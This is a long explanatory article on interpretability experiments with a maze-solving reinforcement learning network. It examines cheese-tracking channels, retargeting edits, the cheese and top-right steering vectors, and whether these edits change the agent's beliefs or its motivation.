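In this formula, p(a) is the probability of move a before resampling and q(a) is its probability after. The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the network goes from probability 1 on one move to probability 1 on another. For comparison, the team resampled eleven channels picked at random from the rest. A footnote gives figures for channel 55 alone and for channel 52, a randomly chosen channel.

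| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 alone | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 alone | 0.06% | 0.06% |

In the table, moving the cheese in the second maze makes a difference for the cheese-tracking channels but hardly any for the others, which supports the hypothesis.

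The strict hypothesis predicts a value near zero for the cheese-tracking channels when the cheese is in the same place (the first column). The measured value is 0.88%. That is about 70% of the change from a random cheese position, and larger than the 0.60% for channels about which the hypothesis makes no claim. Turner thought the numbers were a bit weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true.

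The team offered two explanations. The first is that they had probably picked channels that strongly affect the mouse's moves in general, so disturbing them would change its moves more than disturbing eleven random channels. The figures for channels 55 and 52 fit this, since channel 55 has three times the effect of channel 52 even when the cheese stays put.

Selection explains the difference between the rows better than it explains the 0.88% itself. If a channel's values depended only on the cheese, and the cheese had not moved, resampling the channel would change nothing, however strongly it influenced the moves. So these channels must also depend on something else, which could be the walls, the colours of the maze or the mouse's position. The saved values come from a single run of the network on the other maze and stay fixed while the experimenters move the mouse around the first one. If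 a channel normally responds a little to the mouse's position, resampling destroys that information. Mini and colleagues did not separate these possibilities.

Their second explanation is that the statistic averages over all squares, so many tiny changes can give the same result as one large change at a square that matters. Suppose that a maze has 100 open squares and that resampling shifts the probabilities at the decision square from 0.8 for the cheese and 0.2 for the corner to 0.3 and 0.7. The total variation distance at that square is 0.5. If nothing else changes, the average for the maze is 0.5%, which is smaller than the control figures in the table, even though the mouse now usually goes toward the corner. A reader of the post made a similar complaint and suggested using the move probabilities to calculate where the mouse would end up in the long run, then comparing those destinations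 before and after an edit.

This second explanation is convincing, and the test at the decision squares largely avoids the problem by ignoring the corridors. However, the paper gives no figure for randomly chosen channels on that measure, so there is no baseline for the 11%. Together, the two sets of numbers suggest that the eleven channels influence the mouse mainly, but not only, by carrying the cheese's position, which is a weaker claim than the one the team set out to test.

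### Moving the mouse with one number

Resampling replaces all 256 values in each of the eleven channels. Turner suspected that a much smaller edit would be enough, and that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse. The experimenter picks a target square in the maze, finds the matching cell in the channel's 16×16 grid, sets that cell to +5.5 and lets the network finish its calculation. The picture, the weights and the other 32,767 activations at the layer stay the same.

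The mouse often goes to the chosen spot and ignores the real cheese on the way, which the team calls retargeting. The team tried a range of values on one maze, found that a larger value than normal was more effective, and kept the one that worked best, +5.5, which is about nine times the usual value at the cheese. Each cell in the channel matches a maze square only approximately, because the channel's grid is coarser than the maze.

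An edit that far outside the normal range might work for reasons unrelated to how the network normally operates. The resampling results lessen this concern because they also redirect the mouse, using values that the network itself produced. The team also replaced all of channel 55 with an artificial grid that held about +5.6 at the target and −0.2 everywhere else. The retargeting worked about as well as before, and the mouse was slightly less drawn to the real cheese, presumably because the edit had erased the positive values there.

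That experiment also suggests that the pattern among the negative values matters little, since the mouse behaved much the same after the team flattened it. Negative values can affect the mouse's moves only because the next residual block adds its input to its output. Channel 55 appears to work mainly through a patch of positive values that marks a location.

Retargeting one channel also puts it in conflict with the other ten, which still mark the real cheese. Mini and colleagues point out that if the network had used the cheese to work out where the top right was, these contradictory signals could have badly damaged its ability to get through the maze. In the cases they show, the mouse still walks a sensible route, so its skill at following corridors seems fairly separate from the cheese signals.

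### How well the steering works

For the paper, the team measured retargeting over whole mazes. They needed a score for how strongly the network favours the path to a given square. The plain probability that the mouse walks straight there is a poor choice, because it shrinks with every step and makes distant squares look bad whatever the network does. They used the normalized path probability, which is the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the path:

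P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps from the start to the target, and p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities that the network gives to the correct move at each step. For a three-step path with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and its cube root is about 0.71, which is the path's score. A path on which every move has probability 0.71 also scores 0.71, regardless of its length.

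The team removed the cheese from the first 100 mazes to reduce the variance, then targeted every open square in each maze in turn. On 13×13 mazes, setting one value in channel 55 to +5.5 gave an average score of 0.647, and setting one value in each of the eleven channels to +1.0 gave 0.695. They had tuned the size of both edits for the best retargeting. A third edit used the seven channels they considered most effective (8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89 and 113) at +2.3, and its results fell between the other two.

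Over a ten-step path with the same probability at each step, raising that probability from 0.647 to 0.695 roughly doubles the mouse's chance of walking straight to the target, from 1.3% to 2.6%. Spreading a modest change over eleven channels works better than making a large one in a single channel, which fits the idea that the network represents the cheese's position redundantly.

The score can also overstate the edits' success. It is a poor guide to whether the mouse usually reaches the target, because a geometric mean can hide a single wrong turn. Suppose a path has twenty steps, and the network gives 0.98 to the correct move at nineteen of them but only 0.05 at the fork where the mouse would have to leave its usual route. The score is 0.84, but the chance that the mouse walks the whole path is about 3%. Averages of 0.647 and 0.695 therefore mix squares the mouse would visit anyway, squares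 it reaches because of the edit, and squares that look reachable only because most of the path is a plain corridor. Mini and colleagues partly control for this by dividing the score after the edit by the score before it. The ratio is above 1 at every distance from the usual route, so the edits help on average at every distance.

They also tried putting real cheese on the target square and leaving the activations alone, which steered the mouse better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits outside the eleven channels. That is plausible, and the modest effect of zeroing channel 55 and the resampling results support it, but the comparison does not establish it by itself. An artificial value in one cell is a crude copy of what real cheese produces, so it might steer the mouse less well even if the eleven channels carried all the network's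 information about the cheese.

### Where the steering fails

The mouse normally follows what the paper calls the top-right path, the route from its starting square at the bottom left to the top-right corner. The farther a target is from this path, the worse retargeting works. With the seven-channel edit, the average score is about 0.9 for squares on the path, falls below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away, and levels off near 0.2, which is what a mouse choosing among its five moves at random would score.

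The early demonstrations showed the same pattern. In the maze the team used most, retargeting worked reliably in the top half and less well in the bottom half. They also posted the first three randomly generated mazes they tried with all eleven channels, and in one of these the mouse was hard to steer. The mouse seemed easier to steer in the largest of the three, and the team suggested that large mazes might allow more retargeting. In the paper's later measurements, however, average scores fell as mazes got bigger. When a reader asked how often the edits could send the mouse to the far corners of the largest mazes, Turner guessed about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but said he had not run the numbers.

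The mouse passes up both real cheese and edited cheese signals when they are far from the corner. This makes it more likely that the edits work through the network's ordinary cheese-seeking, because we would not expect an edit that worked by an unrelated mechanism to fail in the same places.

The behavioural statistics left open the possibility that the mouse ignores distant cheese only because it fails to detect it. The examples in the paper show channel 55 marking the cheese in various parts of the maze, so the information is present halfway through the network. The mouse also often ignores a target far from the path even when the signal there is nine times its normal strength. Poor detection in the early layers is therefore unlikely to explain why the mouse ignores distant cheese. The signal might still fade in the seven convolutions that follow, and for this purpose that would be hard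 to distinguish from the mouse registering the cheese and not going to it.

Retargeting is the project's best evidence for an outcome-directed effect. In a large part of the maze, editing only the activations that carry the cheese's position makes the mouse go to a new square. Habits tied only to the shapes of corridors and junctions cannot explain this, because the edit leaves the corridors and junctions unchanged.

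Habits that use the cheese signal are harder to rule out. The network might have learned many local rules such as "at a fork, take the branch on the same side as the cheese", without calculating which branch leads there. In many mazes, a mouse following these rules would take the same branch as one whose network works out the route. It would take the wrong branch when the correct one starts by leading away from the target and doubles back later. The team did not report retargeting scores separately for such targets, and an average over all squares doesn't show which method the network uses. The steep fall-off away from the usual route suggests that the influence toward cheese is narrower than the phrase "pursues the goal of reaching cheese" implies.

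### Channels 42, 55 and 88

Editing different cheese-tracking channels can have different effects. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Mini examined the difference with integrated gradients, which estimates how much each input or internal value contributes to an output, and found evidence that the later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently.

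In shard theory, two channels that both mark the cheese but steer the mouse in different circumstances could belong to two subshards of one cheese-shard. However, Mini and colleagues presented the finding as preliminary. They wrote that they did not know how to use channel 42 reliably, and did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network used any of the eleven channels. The paper gives scores for channel 55 alone, the group of seven and the group of eleven, but no separate score for channel 42 or 88.

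### Belief or motivation

The team called the channels inputs to a "motivational API", by analogy with the interface through which one program controls another. A commenter on the first post objected that channel 55 could simply encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, rather than part of its motivation to seek cheese. If someone moves the cheese, the commenter argued, the agent's model of where it is should obviously change. The positive patch in channel 55 moves with the cheese.

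The objection matters because the two readings describe different kinds of control. Someone who is given the wrong address for a friend will go to the wrong house, but still wants to see the friend. On the commenter's reading, retargeting similarly gives the mouse the wrong location for the cheese without changing its goal.

Grietzer replied that the network has several channels for the cheese's position, such as 42 and 88, and that each seems to start a computation that encourages the mouse to go for the cheese under slightly different conditions. He proposed thinking of each channel as a perceptual gate to its own conditional form of cheese-seeking. On this view, a single all-purpose belief would need only one signal, and the differences between the channels show that perception and motivation are already partly mixed.

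Turner answered that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant, roughly, the part of the network's calculation that locally attracts the mouse to some place, where that place depends on the cheese's location if there is any cheese. Channel 55 belongs to that part, so changing it changes the motivation. He added that any motivation must ultimately consist of operations that are not themselves motivations. Someone who takes one apart will reach a stage where each piece seems only to represent a fact, and will wonder where the motivation went. He said the ability to switch between describing a motivation and describing its parts was possibly what he most wished he could teach people.

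The commenter accepted that motivation has to reduce to simple operations and that changing a belief about the cheese redirects the mouse, but still objected that this doesn't provide what the commenter called scalable control. A capable agent makes complicated plans, so no dependable rule would connect a change in its beliefs to a broad kind of behavior, such as putting all the red balls in the blue basket. Anyone trying to produce that behavior by editing beliefs would have to know how the agent would plan around each false one. The commenter thought that some agents might contain other parts that do allow this kind of control, and would reserve the word "values" for those. A utility function is the classic example, though the commenter noted that agents trained by reinforcement learning might not have one.

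Turner agreed. He did not think this method was a very practical way to redirect an advanced AI, and said that control was not his main interest. He wanted to understand how training builds motivational circuits, so that people could design training with a better idea of what it will produce.

By the end, experiments on the maze network could settle little of what the two sides still disagreed about, but they do favour one description of the channels. The same strong signal in channel 55 attracts the mouse in one part of the maze and not in another. If the signal were the motivation, its strength should determine how strongly the mouse is drawn to the marked square. Instead, the signal seems to supply a location, and the later layers determine how much that location affects the mouse's move. "Belief" is therefore a fair word for the patch of positive numbers, and whatever deserves the name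 "motivation" is mostly in the later layers. Turner's definition is consistent with this because it covers the whole calculation from the signal to the move. Grietzer's gates would be consistent with it only if further measurements confirmed that the channels work under different conditions.

To test motivation in the commenter's sense, an experiment would keep the cheese signal intact and change how the network responds to it, for example by making the mouse avoid the marked square. None of the edits to the eleven channels do this. Zeroing channel 55 weakens cheese-seeking, but making the mouse worse at detecting cheese would also weaken it.

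Later work on another trained agent found a clearer division between channels that mark where things are and channels that mark planned movements. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Unlike the maze network, this one has a memory. They also began by inspecting channels by eye, and labelled most of the 96. Eight mainly mark the positions of targets, boxes or the player. Another 59 mark planned movements. For example, a high value at a square in one of these channels might mean that a box on that square will go right.

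They then checked the labels. Repeatedly erasing the memory in the 59 movement channels reduced the share of puzzles the network solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased a random 37 of the movement channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of cases. The same kinds of channel turned up in four other networks they had trained separately, whereas Mini and colleagues report the eleven cheese-tracking channels for a single network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already found internal plans in a Sokoban agent of the same design, and showed by intervention that these plans affect its moves.

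The cheese-tracking channels correspond to the eight Sokoban channels that mark positions. Editing a Sokoban movement channel changes what the agent intends to do, while it still registers the board correctly. That is closer to what the commenter had in mind, although a plan for one box is much narrower than a general aim. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* found the closest reported equivalent in the maze network: channels in the last convolutional layer that signal a direction to move.

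## Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector

The argument about belief and motivation also applies to the team's first edit, subtracting the cheese vector. This nearly stops the mouse from going for cheese, and Mini and colleagues presented it as a simple way to change an agent's goals without retraining. Later the same month, Turner published a second vector, which draws the mouse toward the top-right corner when added. If each edit acts on a different part of the mouse's motivation, together they would be good evidence for two separate shards.

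### Computing the cheese vector

To compute the cheese vector, the team ran the network on two images of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without, with the mouse on its starting square in both. They recorded the activations at the layer that contains the eleven cheese-tracking channels, then subtracted the activations without cheese from those with cheese.

Suppose a toy network has only two activations at that layer. The picture with cheese gives (1, 3) and the picture without cheese gives (0, 2), so the cheese vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). If the mouse moves to another square where the activations would be (0, 0), subtracting the vector changes them to (−1, −1), and the rest of the network computes the move from those numbers.

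In symbols, write A(c, x) for the activations in a given maze when the cheese is at c and the mouse is at x. Let s be the starting square and ∅ stand for a maze without cheese. The cheese vector V and the edited activations A′ are

V = A(c, s) − A(∅, s)

A′(c, x) = A(c, x) + α · V

where α is −1 for subtracting the vector and +1 for adding it.

When the mouse is on the starting square, the subtraction is trivial. It gives A(∅, s), so the network carries on exactly as if the maze had no cheese. But the team computed V once per maze and then subtracted the same V wherever the mouse was. Let D(x) = A(c, x) − A(∅, x) be the difference that the cheese makes when the mouse is at x. Then V is D(s), and the edited activations are

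A(c, x) − V = A(∅, x) + [D(x) − D(s)]

The term in brackets is an error that disappears only if the cheese changes the activations by the same amount wherever the mouse is, and nothing in the network guarantees this. Several earlier steps set negative numbers to zero, so the effect of the cheese on an activation can depend on what else is in that part of the picture, including the mouse.

The error may still be small in many cases. Convolutions pass information only a short way across the picture, so some activations near the cheese will not depend on the mouse's position. If an activation depends on neither the mouse's starting square nor its current square, the subtraction exactly removes the cheese's effect on it. This should be true of many activations in a large maze, which makes the method's success less surprising than it would seem from the formula alone.

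The team chose the layer by subtracting the vector at every available layer and keeping the one that gave interesting results. A reader of the first post had expected the edit to work at almost any layer. The reader pointed out that subtracting the vector from the input image erases the cheese, and that the same should happen at later layers for as long as the network is mostly decoding the image. The edit would then stop working at the layer where planning began. But Turner recalled that only the chosen layer had given good results, though he had not checked recently. This is puzzling, because information about the mouse and the cheese has had less chance to mix in the earlier layers, so the error term should be smaller there. Choosing the layer this way also means that the published results come from the most favourable one.

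### One hundred mazes

Mini and colleagues measured how subtracting the cheese vector changed the network's move probabilities at the decision square in the mazes from seeds 0 to 99. The median probability of moving toward the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Moving toward the top-right corner became much more likely, while the probabilities of other moves, such as staying put or turning back, hardly changed. The probability of moving toward the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. The team also tried other values of α, which made no appreciable difference.

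Zeroing channel 55 weakened cheese-seeking only slightly. Subtracting the cheese vector has a much larger effect because the vector covers all 128 channels, and everything the later layers receive passes through this layer. Any information about the cheese that isn't in the eleven channels must be in the other 117, which the subtraction also affects.

The team worried that any disturbance of this size might stop the mouse from seeking the cheese. As a control, they added random numbers, about the same size as the vector's entries, to the activations. The arrow map broke up into small, scattered arrows, whereas after the cheese subtraction the mouse still took a sensible route to the top right. So the cheese vector has a more specific effect than random noise. The control isn't a close match, though, because the noise disturbs every part of the layer, while the cheese vector's largest entries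 are presumably near the cheese.

A cheese vector from a different maze makes a better control because it has the right structure but the wrong position. The vector from seed 0 had no effect on the mouse in seed 3, but it was probably applied to a patch of solid wall. The seed 3 maze is only 5×5 and sits in the middle of the grid, surrounded by padding, while the cheese in seed 0 is toward the left of the grid.

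Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect across the 100 mazes. This contradicted the team's first hypothesis, which was that the vector held a general motivation to seek cheese. If it had, subtracting the vector would have weakened the mouse's cheese-seeking and adding it would have strengthened it.

### Blind to cheese in one place

Grietzer then suggested that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place in the image. Subtracting it would make the later layers treat that place as if it had no cheese. Adding it would strengthen the signal that cheese is there, which should make little difference if the network already detects the cheese well.

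If this account is right, a cheese vector should work in any maze that has its cheese in the same place, whatever the walls look like. The mazes from seeds 0 and 795 have the same cheese position but different layouts and wall colours. When the team subtracted the vector from seed 0 in seed 795, the mouse ignored the cheese there as well. The vector often still works when the cheese is up to two squares away horizontally and vertically, and usually fails beyond that. Two maze squares correspond to about 1.3 cells of the layer's 16×16 grid, which is roughly the tolerance one would expect if the vector removes a small patch of activity.

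The pair of seeds 0 and 795 is an easy test, because the unedited mouse is only weakly attracted to the cheese in seed 795, so the subtraction had little to remove. The limit of about two squares is more informative, because a vector that reduced the mouse's interest in cheese generally should still work when the cheese is moved three squares to the left.

The account also predicts that subtracting the vector will have the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. The team compared the arrow maps for the two treatments. The algebra guarantees a match only at the starting square, but in seeds 0 and 12 the maps are practically identical at every square. In seed 7 they differ. Mini and colleagues report that the two treatments are often equivalent, with exceptions in a few mazes, but give no count. They conclude that hiding the cheese is an important but incomplete approximation to what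 the vector does.

The size of the maze might explain the exception. Seed 7 is another 5×5 maze, so the mouse is never more than a few squares from the cheese. The error term D(x) − D(s) should be largest in such a maze, because the same activations respond to both the mouse and the cheese. If that is the cause, the subtraction only partly blinds the network to the cheese in seed 7, and the exception is not evidence that the vector has some further role. One could check this by comparing maze size with the difference between the two arrow maps in all 100 mazes.

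Adding the cheese vector failed to increase cheese-seeking, which fits the blinding account but does not add much support to it. In many mazes the mouse already takes the cheese branch with high probability, so there is little room for an increase. In the others, it tends to ignore cheese in places where even the much stronger signals of the retargeting experiments often failed to attract it, so doubling the ordinary signal is unlikely to attract it either. Adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in seed 0 for the network trained with the 6×6 region, so the asymmetry between subtraction and addition isn't a general rule.

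### What this means for motivation

If the blinding account is right, subtracting the cheese vector removes information about where the cheese is without changing the motivation to seek it. The mouse goes to the top right because the later layers no longer receive a signal that there is cheese at that location. If the cheese were moved four squares away and the same vector subtracted, the mouse should go to the cheese again.

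The first post was inconsistent about this. It introduced the subtraction as a way to change agents' goals and said that the edited policy does not act as if it can't see the cheese, but a few paragraphs later it reported that the policy often does. The paper's appendix says the subtraction probably removes the ability to see cheese at a location.

Turner defines motivation broadly enough to cover the whole calculation that attracts the mouse to a place that depends on the cheese. This partly justifies the original wording, because cutting off the input to that calculation changes what it produces. But on this definition, deleting the cheese from the picture would also count as editing the mouse's motivation, which would be unremarkable.

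There is an earlier result of the same kind. In work that Mini and colleagues compare with their own, Jacob Hilton and colleagues blinded a CoinRun agent to objects in the game with small, targeted edits to the model. They used optimization to find the edits, whereas the cheese vector takes one subtraction. One of those objects was a buzzsaw, and before the maze project was far along, Turner had given a 70% chance that vectors like his would work at least as well as the buzzsaw edit. He lowered this to 40% when he realized that the buzzsaw moves around the picture. That is a problem only for a vector tied to one location. An edit that changed the agent's attitude to buzzsaws would work wherever the buzzsaw was. (He later raised the figure to 60% on the strength of other results.)

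### The top-right vector

The top-right vector came out of a disagreement within the team. Turner was optimistic that simple vectors would be useful for steering language models. A colleague objected that, if so, the maze network should contain more than one, and Turner agreed. He had already looked for others in January 2023 and failed, and he decided that another failed day would make him much more pessimistic. He thought for five minutes and tried his first idea, which worked, though he had given it a 30% chance.

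The idea depended on Grietzer's observation that the mouse heads for the top right more strongly when the highest square it can reach on that side is closer to the extreme top-right corner of the grid. In many mazes, walls close off that corner, and the highest reachable square is some way below it.

To compute the top-right vector, Turner took a maze and made a copy in which he opened a path to the extreme top-right corner. He left the cheese as it was and put the mouse on the starting square in both. He ran the network on each maze and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the copy, at the same layer as before. He then added the result to the activations at every mouse position in the original maze. The path matters, because in his experience an isolated open square in the corner, with no way to reach it, doesn't produce a working vector. (The formula in the main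 text of the October 2023 paper reverses the subtraction and leaves the cheese out of the modified maze. The paper's appendix and Turner's post both give the recipe described here.)

In seed 0, the unedited mouse moves away from the cheese, heads broadly up and to the right, and settles in a dead end well short of the top. With the vector added, it continues to the top right. Most of the change is in the upper right quarter of the maze. In seed 2, the vector makes the mouse much more likely to reach the corner, and in seed 22 it redirects a mouse that would otherwise have gone to a dead end. The vector has no effect in seed 1, which is only a 3×3 maze. Turner found that the effect is usually weaker in smaller mazes but did not know why.

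Mini and colleagues added the top-right vector in 100 mazes and found that the network became more likely to move toward the corner at the decision squares. They describe the effect as strong.

Turner also varied the strength of the edit in seed 0. At half strength the vector had minor effects, and at full strength it attracted the mouse strongly to the corner. At five and ten times full strength, the mouse still behaved reasonably, and the most visible change was that it went up instead of down in the rightmost column. At twenty times, the policy had broken down, and the network strongly favoured moving down or left at every square. Turner was surprised that this hadn't happened sooner, since training had never produced activations like these. One reader suggested that the network's calculations are roughly linear over certain ranges, so moderate additions have proportionate effects, but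 a large enough addition pushes the calculations outside those ranges.

### Vectors from other mazes

A top-right vector often works in mazes other than the one it came from. The vector from seed 0 took the mouse to the corner in seed 2. It worked less well in seed 28, where the mouse seemed to be influenced to go up and then right but didn't quite reach the corner. Oddly, the vector from the tiny seed 1 maze made the mouse navigate competently to the centre of seed 60, a larger maze.

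Turner and several readers were surprised that a top-right vector from one maze worked in another. He had expected an internal motivation to go to the top right to be mixed with information about where the walls were, which would have made the vector useless in other mazes. A reader suggested that the vector might set how the network weighs its habits against each other, which need not depend on the layout.

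The top-right vector may transfer between mazes simply because the extreme top-right corner, where the squares were altered, is in the same place in every picture. The cheese vector likewise transfers between mazes when the cheese is in the same position. Dependence on position would also explain the odd result in seed 60. A 3×3 maze lies in the middle of the grid, so a vector computed from changes to it should mostly affect activations near the middle of the picture, which is where the mouse went. It is hard to see why a vector that increased a general desire to go to the top right would send the mouse to the centre.

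### A path that is not there

Subtracting the top-right vector does not make the mouse less likely to go to the top right. Turner saw practically no change in seeds 0 and 2, and the paper reports the same result for 100 mazes. Turner wrote that he did not know why.

The paper's hypothesis is that the network tracks how much priority to give the top-right corner, and that adding the vector raises this priority. Subtracting the vector should then lower it, unless it is already at its minimum, which is unlikely given the mouse's ordinary behaviour.

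Readers of Turner's post suggested that the top-right vector changes the network's perception of the maze but not its values. One of them imagined a mouse with a deliberately oversimplified utility function, x + y + 10 for finding the cheese, where x and y are the coordinates of the square it ends up on. Suppose the best open square toward the top right has x + y = 36, and the cheese is on a square with x + y = 30. The mouse goes to the cheese, which gives it a utility of 40. If its activations indicate an open path to the corner square at (24, 24), it heads there instead, because the same utility function gives that square 48. In this explanation, adding the vector creates the illusion of a path, and subtracting it does nothing because there was no path to remove.

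Another reader was not persuaded, arguing that the network would register a path only to compute something else from it, such as how attractive the top right is. On this view, subtracting a vector that included this attractiveness should have some effect, whether or not the maze had a path. The two explanations therefore differ on how far the calculation has progressed at the edited layer. This reader suggested repeating the edit at a later layer, where the vector would be more likely to contain the attractiveness itself and the asymmetry might weaken. The reader also noted that it would be easy to look for activations that vary with the distance from the highest reachable square to the corner. Turner replied only about the cheese vector, which he remembered had not worked at other layers, so his reply leaves the test of the top-right vector open.

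The algebra supports the interpretation that the top-right vector creates the illusion of an open path. When the mouse is on the starting square, adding the vector to the original maze's activations gives exactly the activations of the maze with the open path, so the edited network must respond as though the path existed. On other squares the match is approximate, as it is for the cheese vector.

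The same reasoning suggests why each vector works in only one direction. Subtracting the cheese vector moves the activations toward those of a real maze without cheese, and adding the top-right vector moves them toward those of a real maze with an open path. The opposite edits move the activations away from those of both mazes in each pair. Adding the cheese vector on the starting square gives 2A(c, s) − A(∅, s), which need not correspond to any maze, and there is no particular reason for the network to respond as if the cheese were especially desirable. Such edits can still have an effect, as the 6×6 network shows, but the cases where they have none are much less surprising.

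The network sets negative numbers to zero, which could also help explain why subtracting the top-right vector fails. If the subtraction pushes activations below zero, how far below may matter little to the later layers, as with the negative values in channel 55. This can't explain why adding the cheese vector fails, since that edit mostly makes positive activations larger.

### Two influences or one

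When Turner and his colleagues subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector together, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They had thought the edits might interfere with each other and were surprised that the effects combined. Turner took this as a reason for optimism about the method in general. By the time he published the top-right vector, the team had already run a preliminary trial of the method on the language model GPT-2.

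One reader put the claim of additivity into a form that can be tested. Let f be the calculation from the edited layer to the network's output, a the ordinary activations, v the top-right vector and w the cheese vector, and define

Δ(s, t) = f(a + t·v + s·w) − f(a)

Let s and t be the strengths of the two edits. If the vectors act independently, Δ(s, t) should equal Δ(s, 0) + Δ(0, t). Turner's results suggest that this is roughly true when s is negative, t is positive and neither is too large. The reader wanted to know whether it also holds outside that range, and found it strange that the effects stop abruptly where s and t change sign.

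The combination the team tried is also an easy one. At the decision square, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector both send the mouse along the corner branch, so they have little opportunity to conflict. A more revealing test would strengthen both attractions and check whether the mouse's choice depended on their relative strength. The team could not do this with these vectors, because adding the cheese vector has no effect.

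The probabilities at the decision square can't show that each vector affects only one tendency, either. The move probabilities must add up to 1, and the subtraction hardly changes the other moves, so nearly all the probability that the cheese branch loses goes to the corner branch. A network with a single overall preference would give the same result. The arrow maps are more useful because they cover the rest of the maze. In seed 0, where the cheese is on the left, most of the change from the top-right vector is in the upper right quarter, and the arrows near the cheese mostly keep their direction. One would expect this if the two attractions were separate, but also from a local change to the picture.

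Subtracting the cheese vector for a given location makes the mouse lose interest in cheese there, but the mouse still finds its way to the top right. This is half of what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, which they use to show that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. A patient who can speak but not read isn't enough, since reading may just be harder, so they also look for a patient who can read but not speak. In the maze network, the other half would be a mouse that no longer seeks the top-right corner but still goes out of its way for cheese. Subtracting the top-right vector should have produced this behavior, but it did not.

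Even the half of the case that the team has made is weaker than it looks if the subtraction only hides the cheese, since deleting the cheese from the picture also sends the mouse to the top right. The experiment does show that information about the cheese and information about the route are not hopelessly entangled halfway through the network, because subtracting one fixed vector there can remove the cheese while the mouse can still get through the maze. But separate information can still serve a single motivation. An imaginary mouse with one utility function, containing one term for position and another for cheese, would respond to both vectors in much the same way as the real network.

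A further difficulty is that the unedited mouse stops well short of the corner in seed 0 and several other mazes. Shortly before publishing the first post, the team stopped treating these mazes as exceptions. Mini and colleagues wrote in that post that the agent's goals "are not some combination" of getting the cheese and going to the top-right region, though they still thought it had some kind of top-right goal.

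This correction makes the top-right vector harder to interpret. If the mouse in seed 0 was already trying to reach the corner and gave up too early, the vector strengthened an existing influence. If the mouse was heading for the dead end, or for something the dead end resembles, the vector gave it a new destination. Turner thought it reasonable to say that the vector makes the network "want" the corner more, if "want" means only that the network is influenced, in some contexts, to steer toward the corner, though he could imagine changing his mind.

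The team's account also has no vector for the places where the mouse usually stops. A vector requires a pair of pictures, which are easy to make for the cheese and the open corner because both can be added to a maze or removed. Nobody knew what to change in seed 0 to make the dead end less attractive, and until someone does, the same method cannot isolate whatever influence takes the mouse there.

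## How the later layers turn cheese position into a move

The cheese vector and the top-right vector act halfway through the network, where the activations still form a rough map of the maze. Seven more convolutions and two fully connected layers, in which every output can depend on every input, then turn that map into a move. Two researchers outside the original team studied this part of the network, one in July 2023 and the other in September 2024.

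### Two mazes that differ by one wall

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (July 2023), a final project on a training programme, compares two mazes that differ in a single wall. The mouse has to go up to reach the cheese in one maze and right in the other. An activation might carry the information about which way to go if it changes a lot between the two mazes, compared with its usual spread over random mazes, but it cannot if its value is the same in both.

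Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer changed a great deal. Summing its values gives one number per picture, and nothing cancels because the layer has already set negative values to zero. Rotating the two mazes gives eight mazes, and the way to the cheese is up in two of them. The sum was 36.7 and 35.3 in those two, and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six.

The sum doesn't depend on where the values lie in the grid. The author also checked their positions, and found only that the high values occur around the mouse. In the middle of the network, channel 55 is instead high at the cheese. So the later layers convert a signal about where the cheese is into a signal, at the mouse's position, about which way to go.

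In a further test on random 25×25 mazes, a high sum usually meant that the path to the cheese led up. When the cheese was in the training region, a sum above 30 made this almost certain. The author then put the mouse on decision squares where the sum was above 30 and recorded its most likely move. Channel 73 indicated "right" in the same way. The table gives percentages of mazes.

| Channel and cheese position | Mouse follows the channel, to the cheese | Mouse follows the channel, to the corner | Mouse goes another way, leaving the cheese branch | Mouse goes another way, leaving the corner branch |
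|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 (up), training region | 99.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 121 (up), elsewhere | 34.7 | 60.4 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 73 (right), training region | 98 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 73 (right), elsewhere | 33 | 65 | 0 | 2 |

When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still goes up in about 95% of the mazes where channel 121 is high, even though the cheese is usually not in that direction.

The rows for the training region rule out the idea that these channels only express a pull toward the corner. A channel that did so would be high when the corner branch led up. With cheese in the training region, channel 121 was high almost only when the cheese branch led up, even though the corner was close by. Outside the region its signal is mixed, and it points to the corner about three times in five.

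The author warns against overinterpreting the contrast between the rows. When the cheese is in the training region, the decision square is on average closer to both the cheese and the corner, and the author did not control for this. All the mazes were also the largest size, where the cheese can be very far away, so the low share of mice on the cheese branch isn't comparable with the 71.4% in the regression data. The chance that channel 121 points to the cheese falls as the cheese gets farther from the corner, consistent with that regression.

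To test whether channel 121 causes the mouse to go up, the author set all its values to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where the mouse should seldom need to go up. The mazes were 15×15 because the mouse hardly ever finds cheese in that corner of a 25×25 maze. The mouse reached the cheese in 40% of the mazes without the edit and in 52% with it. It succeeded only with the edit in 15.7% of mazes, and only without it in 3.5%. Random moves can make two runs differ, but they should favour the edited and unedited runs about equally often, so the channel does push the mouse upward.

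### Adding up the pushes

From these results the author proposed a model of the whole decision. The network contains many components that respond to different inputs, and each one pushes for a particular move when it is active. Some push along the path to the cheese and some along the path to the corner. The last layers add up the pushes, and the mouse goes where the total is larger. In an idealized form, with cᵢ for the strength of component i and wᵢ(a) for how hard it pushes for move a,

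S(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ(a) · cᵢ

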